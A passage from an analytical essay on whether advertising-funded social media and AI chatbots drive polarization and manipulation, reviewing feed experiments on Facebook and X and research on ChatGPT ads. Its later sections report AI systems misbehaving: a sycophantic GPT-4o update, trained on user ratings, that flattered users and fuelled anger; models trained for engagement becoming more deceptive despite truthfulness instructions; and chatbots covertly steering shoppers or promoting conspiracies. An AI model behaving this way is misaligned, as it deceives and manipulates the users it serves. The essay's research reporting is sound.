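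This is strong evidence that targeted political ads were not manipulating voters on a large scale, at least in the last weeks of a presidential race. However, Meta replaced the political ads with other ads, so it still made its money from advertising. If advertising revenue gives Facebook a reason to promote outrage, removing campaign ads would not take that reason away. The experiment that hid all ads from some Facebook users has the same limitation.

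### Experiments on X

Two experiments on X did find political effects. Both teams worked without the company's help.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds as they scrolled (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension moved posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes down the feed for some participants and added more such posts for others. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with altered feeds on the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it.

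Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues say each change is about as large as three years of the long-run trend in American opinion. The hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but this effect had worn off by the final survey.

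The estimates are rough, and the true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4 points. Moving 85 posts a day down the feed had about the same effect as adding 11, which is odd because one would expect the larger change to matter more. The researchers surveyed people the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the warmer feelings lasted. Still, the two groups' feelings moved in opposite directions, as they should if hostile posts make people dislike the other party.

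People who saw fewer hostile posts did not use X significantly less, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. This is awkward for Acemoglu and Johnson, because if X loses almost no engagement by showing a calmer feed, advertising revenue gives it little reason to keep showing hostile posts. However, most of the measured differences in engagement were in the direction Acemoglu and Johnson would expect, and a loss too small for this experiment to detect could still matter to a company with millions of users.

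In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). About a quarter of the users had been on the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

Turning the algorithm on moved users to the right. The priority they gave to issues such as immigration and crime rose by 0.11 standard deviations, and their sympathy for the Kremlin's view of the war in Ukraine rose by 0.12. They were also more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Turning the algorithm off had no such effects. Neither turning it on nor turning it off changed affective polarization.

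Differences between the two feeds help explain the shift. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed 58% fewer posts from news organizations and 27% more from political activists, and it promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. Users who were moved to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists. When other users were moved to the chronological feed, they kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm, so their feeds stayed much the same.

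Gauthier and colleagues describe this as a change in opinion without a change in polarization, meaning affective polarization. But the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. If so, the algorithm increased issue polarization, the gap between the parties on policy. The sample was too small to be sure that the groups differed.

### Why the results differ

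The Meta experiments were probably large enough to detect the effect that Piccardi and colleagues found. Three years of growth in affective polarization at the long-run rate is about 0.06 standard deviations, and the political-ads experiment could have detected a change of that size.

A better explanation is that the experiments changed different things. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts but adds untrustworthy ones, and the effects may cancel out. In Stanford University's report (2025) on the published version of the re-ranking experiment, the researchers call chronological feeds and deactivation blunt instruments. Their own extension removed the particular posts they expected to do harm. It also had more to remove, since political posts made up about a third of what participants saw on X, and hostile political posts about a tenth, after the researchers excluded people whose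 feeds contained hardly any politics.

The Meta researchers also turned off the algorithm for people who had used it for years. The X results suggest that much of its influence persists through the accounts people follow, even after it is turned off. Gauthier and colleagues offer this as a reason the Meta experiment with chronological feeds found no effect. This explanation is plausible, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

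This still does not explain why affective polarization changed in one X experiment and not in the other. Perhaps X's algorithm has less effect than the browser extension on how much hostility people see. The extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, while the earlier audit of Twitter found only a moderate difference in hostility between the algorithm's picks and the chronological feed. If so, hostile posts make people dislike each other, but ranking is responsible for only some of the hostile posts they see.

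### The sceptical case

Social media is harder to blame for people's belief in misinformation than for their exposure to it. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026) followed one group of Americans during the 2020 election and another during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers tracked how much time people spent on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram, and repeatedly asked them to judge true and false claims that had recently spread online. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score, people averaged about 0.75. The tracking data showed no link between their scores and time spent on any of the four platforms.

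This was not an experiment, and time spent on YouTube is a poor measure of what someone watched there. Li and colleagues also note that a small number of people consume a disproportionate share of false information online, a point Budak and colleagues also stressed in *Nature* in 2024. An average over all users could easily miss the effects on these people. This matters more for violence than for elections, because a few thousand dedicated extremists can commit many hate crimes but cannot decide most elections. Müller and Schwarz linked higher Twitter use to more anti-Muslim crimes only in counties with hate groups.

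Sceptics can also point out that American affective polarization was growing long before Facebook existed. Müller and Schwarz mention earlier studies that found no correlation, or even a negative one, between social media use and polarization. A trend that started in the 1970s must have had other causes, such as the economic ones that Acemoglu now emphasizes. Social media could still have added to it later, because the average rate of increase since 1978 could hide a faster rise in recent years.

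### Effects on a whole society

Acemoglu and Johnson's best reply is that these experiments changed the feeds of a few people while the rest of the country carried on as before. Allcott and colleagues accept this limitation. They write that if Facebook disappeared altogether, people might get their information differently and news organizations might cover different stories. An experiment that removes individual users from Facebook cannot measure such changes.

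Some evidence suggests that social media could have large effects on people who don't use it. Müller and Schwarz found that when Trump tweeted more about Muslims, cable news mentioned Muslims more, with the clearest link at Fox News. An increase of one standard deviation in such tweets went with a 96% increase in coverage. This estimate again relies on the days Trump played golf, so the exact figure deserves little trust. But if television repeats what politicians post, a viewer who has never used Twitter is still exposed to those posts, and paying one person to quit will make little difference to what that person hears.

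Studies of whole areas can capture more of this. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz 2017), an earlier study of Germany, found that hostility to refugees on Facebook predicted crimes against refugees in places with more social media users. Müller and Schwarz used major Facebook and internet outages, which cut off many people at once, to establish that the link was causal. Both their studies find harm where most experiments on individuals do not. But they also measure violence instead of ordinary opinion, which may explain the difference as much as the method does.

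Acemoglu and Johnson cite another way that studying individuals can mislead. In what the economists Bursztyn, Handel, Jimenez and Roth call a "product market trap", people keep using a platform for fear of missing out, even though they would prefer it not to exist. Suppose a student would want $50 to leave an app while her friends stayed, but would pay $10 for all of them to leave together. A researcher who pays students to leave one at a time will conclude that the app is worth $50 to her, even though she would be better off if none of them used it. The $32 a month that users wanted for giving up Facebook could overstate its value to them in the same way.

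The trap is a good reason to distrust those valuations, but showing that experiments have missed an effect on polarization would take separate evidence about politics. The trap also does not depend on advertising. It exists because the student's friends are on the app, and she might pay a monthly fee for the same reason.

Regulators and courts have so far acted mainly on harm to users themselves, especially young ones. As PPC Land reports, the European Commission found in February 2026 that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations appeared to break EU law, and in July it reached a similar preliminary finding about addictive design on Facebook and Instagram. On August 5, a US federal judge declined to block a California law on how platforms design their services for minors, ruling that ranking posts by predicted engagement is not editorial judgment.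 The next day, a New Mexico court issued a $567 million order against Meta over harm to teenagers. These actions support the claim that platforms pursue engagement at their users' expense, but they concern compulsive use and young people's health, and a platform can cause both kinds of harm without changing anyone's politics. Using the 2020 deactivation experiments, Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, found that people felt slightly better after leaving, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. In an exploratory analysis, they traced the Instagram effect to women under 25. In the same experiments, people's feelings about the other party hardly changed.

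## Will AI repeat the pattern?

Acemoglu and Johnson's two predictions about AI have fared differently so far. AI has made ad-funded platforms better at selling ads, but there is little evidence yet of how this affects politics. ChatGPT, the most popular AI assistant, now shows ads too, but its owner, OpenAI, still earns nearly all its money in other ways.

### AI on platforms that already sell ads

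Meta offers advertisers a language model that rewrites the text of their ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company improved it. The older model imitated good ads. The researchers used records of which ads people had clicked to train a new model to write text that gets clicks. In a ten-week test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, the new model's ads got 6.7% more clicks per view. The fourth premise is that AI makes targeting and manipulation more profitable, and this result supports only the claim about profit. The test did not measure whether the extra clicks came from clearer ads or more misleading ones.

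Meta also uses AI to choose what people see. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that better recommendations had raised time spent by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in one quarter. He also said a new model for selecting ads had increased purchases and other actions that advertisers want by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. These are the company's own figures, and they don't separate time spent on cooking videos from time spent on posts that provoke political anger.

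Since December 2025 Meta has used conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose posts and ads in most countries. Someone who chats about hiking may see ads for boots. Meta says it excludes conversations about sensitive subjects such as religion, health or politics. The practice is still close to what Acemoglu told the Senate he feared, because people tell a chatbot about worries that a platform could otherwise only guess at from their clicks.

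AI has also increased the supply of political material, with less visible effect than many people expected. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, cites a *New York Times* report that campaigns spent at least $137 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm elections. But as of late October, Harvard's Ash Center had found no standout case of deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) significantly misleading a group of voters. That is reassuring about deepfakes, but we can learn little from it about the effect of thousands of forgettable posts that each make people slightly angrier.

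The same technology could make feeds calmer. The browser extension that made X users feel warmer toward the other party used a language model to find hostile posts and move them down the feed. Meta could do this too, if it were willing to risk losing some engagement.

### Advertising comes to ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, for adults in the United States. According to PPC Land, OpenAI charged $60 for every thousand times an ad appeared and required advertisers to commit at least $200,000. Within six weeks the ad business was earning at a rate of $100 million a year, and OpenAI had hired a former Meta advertising executive to run it. In May the company let businesses buy ads themselves and pay only when somebody clicked.

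Growth since then has been fast. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the annual rate, which projects recent revenue over twelve months, at $1 billion on August 31. By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In early December, the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the rate had been $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a big day for online shopping. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) points out that the last figure may be a holiday peak.

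Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) puts the company's total revenue at roughly $50 billion a year at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. Ads therefore bring in about 4% of revenue using the pre-holiday ad figure and 6% using the Cyber Monday one, up from roughly 2% in August. Meta gets more than 95% of its revenue from ads. The pre-holiday figure of $2 billion comes to less than $2 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

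The journalist John Battelle, who wrote a history of Google's rise, thinks OpenAI hopes to repeat it. But in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, Battelle (2026) adds that the story is not really the same. One difference is that Google and Facebook had to find their users while they were building their ad businesses, whereas OpenAI already had about a billion. This makes OpenAI's ad growth look more impressive than it is.

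OpenAI's competitors have taken different positions on ads. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads, and ran a Super Bowl commercial mocking ads in chatbots. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that Google had no plans for ads in its Gemini assistant, though it already sold ads around the AI-written answers in its search engine. Zuckerberg has told investors that he sees a large opportunity for ads or product recommendations in Meta AI. Only Anthropic has made a public commitment, and it has left itself room to change its mind if it explains why.

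### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI shows ads to adults on its free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription that cost $8 a month in the United States at its launch there. One of its own examples is a user who asks for Mexican dishes for a dinner party and sees an ad for hot sauce under the recipes. Two accounts of the system, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) and Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, together with OpenAI's own pages, give roughly these steps:

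1. ChatGPT writes the recipes. A separate ads system works from the same conversation, and if it is slow or breaks down, the answer appears anyway.
2. The ads system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. It uses them to find ads that might match.
3. A language model trained for the job interprets what the user wants, taking earlier messages into account, and nominates ads.
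4. The system runs an auction. OpenAI says that it selects ads by their expected relevance and outcomes, using signals such as the user's intent and the web page the ad leads to.
5. The winning ad appears below the answer with a label. In most campaigns the advertiser pays for a click or bids for a result such as a purchase.

Depending on the country and the user's settings, the ad system can also draw on the user's wider history with ChatGPT. Advertisers do not see the conversations. In the original test, OpenAI kept ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Under that rule, a political argument in ChatGPT would earn no advertising revenue however long it went on, whereas one on Facebook can keep people scrolling past ads.

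This design makes it hard for an advertiser to buy a sentence in a particular answer, but it does not determine how OpenAI trains the model that writes the answers. If the company rewarded that model for conversations that led to purchases, the answers could become more commercial even if the ad system and the model exchanged no information. OpenAI says it does not do this, and an ads manager at the company told reporters that paid placements have no bearing on how the core model operates (Quartz, 2026). But *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes the fair point that users cannot check this without access to the training data and methods.

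### Will OpenAI keep its promises?

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned on the day the ad test began. In a *New York Times* essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.* (2026), she wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts, partly because they believed it had no ulterior motive. She did not object to advertising in itself, but she worried that ads based on these confessions could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect. She recalled that Facebook had once promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, and had later abandoned these promises under pressure to grow. She expected the first ads in ChatGPT to follow OpenAI's rules and later ones to follow them less closely.

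OpenAI had addressed such concerns the month before, with the principles published in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Under these principles, ads do not influence answers, conversations stay private from advertisers, and users can turn off personalization or pay for a plan without ads. OpenAI also says it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust before revenue. It defends ads as a way to give more access to AI to people who cannot pay.

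Ten months is too short to show who is right. OpenAI has not openly broken any of these principles, but its advertising has gone well beyond labelled boxes at the bottom of an answer. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as chatbots, paid for by a business, that users can talk to after clicking an ad. A visual format followed in October, showing pictures from one grocery's ads while ChatGPT generated an image (OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026)). In November the company signed deals with two ad-technology firms to fill unused ad space in ChatGPT, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

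OpenAI does face the financial pressure Hitzig described. Forlini reports that its revenue was about 20% below internal expectations in November and that the company expected to burn through $45 billion this year. Facebook was already profitable when it weakened some of its promises.

In March OpenAI reported that few people dismissed its ads and that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is good evidence that the ad boxes do not annoy people much, but it could not reveal subtle steering inside the answers, because people who do not notice steering have no reason to lose trust.

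### When ads move into the answer

For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers and tested it with 179 people. Participants had trouble noticing the ads, and they rated answers with unlabelled ads higher than answers without ads. Once the researchers disclosed the ads, people called them manipulative and intrusive. A company that relied only on user ratings would therefore have concluded that hidden ads improved its chatbot.

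In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested how much a seller might gain from a chatbot that covertly steers shoppers. About 2,000 people chose an e-book using either a normal search page or a chatbot, and the researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the search page gave these books better positions, 22% of people chose one, compared with 61% when the chatbot tried to persuade them. Labelling the books as sponsored made no significant difference, and most people did not realize that the chatbot was steering them.

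ChatGPT's ads sit outside the answer, which makes them more like the search page. The experiment therefore does not show that they manipulate anyone now, but it does show how much revenue OpenAI might be forgoing, which is a reason to take Hitzig's prediction seriously. Sponsored Agents are closer to the persuasive chatbot, although a user has to click an ad to reach one and presumably knows who is paying for it.

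Competition between advertisers may make the persuasion less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over an audience when selling products, running for office or posting on social media. Other language models played the audience and chose between competing messages. The researchers trained the two models toward the winning messages, then checked the models' messages for claims that the source material did not support.

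| Setting | Gain from training | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

This happened even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. El and Zou's result is the closest thing to a direct test of the idea that AI trained for engagement will learn to mislead. Its weakness is that no humans took part. Simulated shoppers may believe exaggerations that real ones would reject, and a language model also did the checking. The result also concerns AI that writes messages to win sales or votes, so it applies more to Meta's click-trained ad writer or a Sponsored Agent than to ChatGPT's ordinary answers. Anyone seeking sales or votes has an incentive to mislead wherever the message appears,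 including on a service that charges its users.

### Flattery without advertising

OpenAI had trouble with optimizing for approval before it sold any ads. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it strikingly sycophantic, meaning prone to flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy. The company withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

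OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that limited flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was wrong, but users in trials seemed to like the new version, so the company released it.

This counts against a simple version of Acemoglu and Johnson's argument. ChatGPT was funded by subscriptions and business customers at the time, and it still learned to tell people what they wanted to hear. A company that sells subscriptions also has a reason to please its customers. Advertising could strengthen this incentive, because free users who enjoy flattery would now bring in money instead of only costing money. OpenAI did withdraw a model that its users had rated well, but it is unclear whether it would do so as quickly if most of its revenue came from ads.

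### Why a chatbot is not a feed

Showing one more post costs Facebook almost nothing, but every chatbot answer uses computing power. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and its estimated computing costs at more than $9 billion. Suppose an answer costs one cent and an ad earns six cents, the opening price. If one answer in ten carries an ad, ten answers cost ten cents and earn six, so longer chats lose the company money. If two in ten carry an ad, the same ten answers earn twelve cents, and the company makes a small profit.

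So an ad-funded chatbot gains more from conversations about things people might buy than from holding their attention. OpenAI's marketing chief for business customers said in August that 20% of ChatGPT users show "commercial intent", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. The most profitable change would be to raise that share, for example by turning a complaint about back pain into a discussion of mattresses. That would be a nuisance, and sometimes worse, but a different harm from political outrage. The cost argument will also weaken as computing gets cheaper.

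A chatbot does not pass posts from one user to another, so articles don't go viral inside ChatGPT and users can't gain followers there by insulting the other party. Acemoglu's model of misinformation does not apply, because it assumes that users share articles and worry about what their contacts will think. A sycophantic assistant could still leave each user's opinions unchallenged, and one company's mistake can reach a billion people at once, which no single Facebook post does.

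Acemoglu and colleagues' model of advertising also fits chatbots imperfectly. They had in mind ads based on past browsing, free-trial offers in social feeds and promotions for novelty products, and they accept that the model suits search-like services less well. Someone who searches for running shoes already wants them, so an ad is more likely to help and less likely to interrupt. Chatbots are partly search-like. Kotran cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 42% of American adults used them to search for information, more than for any other purpose.

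Two extensions of the model seem relevant to chatbots. In one, the platform chooses how persuasive its ads are, which gives it more reason to target naive users, who overrate the information in ads. In the other, sellers can sometimes tell naive and sophisticated users apart and charge them different prices, which always leaves the naive ones worse off. An assistant that has read months of someone's conversations might be very good at telling whether that person is naive or sophisticated. An ads system that optimizes for purchases could learn that some people buy whatever it shows them, even if nobody at OpenAI intended it.

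Kotran argues, more hopefully, that AI differs from social media in who pays for it. Lawyers, bankers and consultants need accurate answers, so companies that want their business have to build accurate models, which then benefit everyone else. Subscriptions, businesses and software developers still provide well over 90% of OpenAI's income, which supports the first part of this argument. But other users may not benefit, because a company can give free users a different model from the one it sells to law firms, or train the same model to behave differently with them. OpenAI already had many business customers when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o.

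### What chatbots do to beliefs

Chatbots can weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. The participants then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of the belief. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker judged 99% of a sample of the chatbot's claims to be true.

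Kotran expects something similar to happen across society, as people who turn to chatbots instead of scrolling get better information and see less polarizing fringe content. He credits the idea to a simulation that John Burn-Murdoch published in the *Financial Times* in March 2026. The idea is plausible and, if correct, would mean the opposite of what Acemoglu and Johnson predict. But a simulation cannot establish how real people change their minds over years of use, and people who want partisan outrage can still get it elsewhere.

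Making chatbots more persuasive can also make them less truthful. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more so. The most persuasive chatbots made many factual claims, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make those claims less accurate. This evidence suggests that an advertiser or a campaign that paid for a more persuasive chatbot would also get more false claims.

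Costello and other colleagues later tested whether a chatbot could also spread belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), they told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. It was about as good at increasing belief as at reducing it, and OpenAI's safeguards did little to stop it from promoting the conspiracy. Participants also rated the chatbot that promoted the conspiracy more highly than the one that debunked it, so a company that trained on user ratings might favour the chatbot that misleads people. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its power to mislead. This instruction is easy to add, but only if the company that runs the chatbot is willing to do so.
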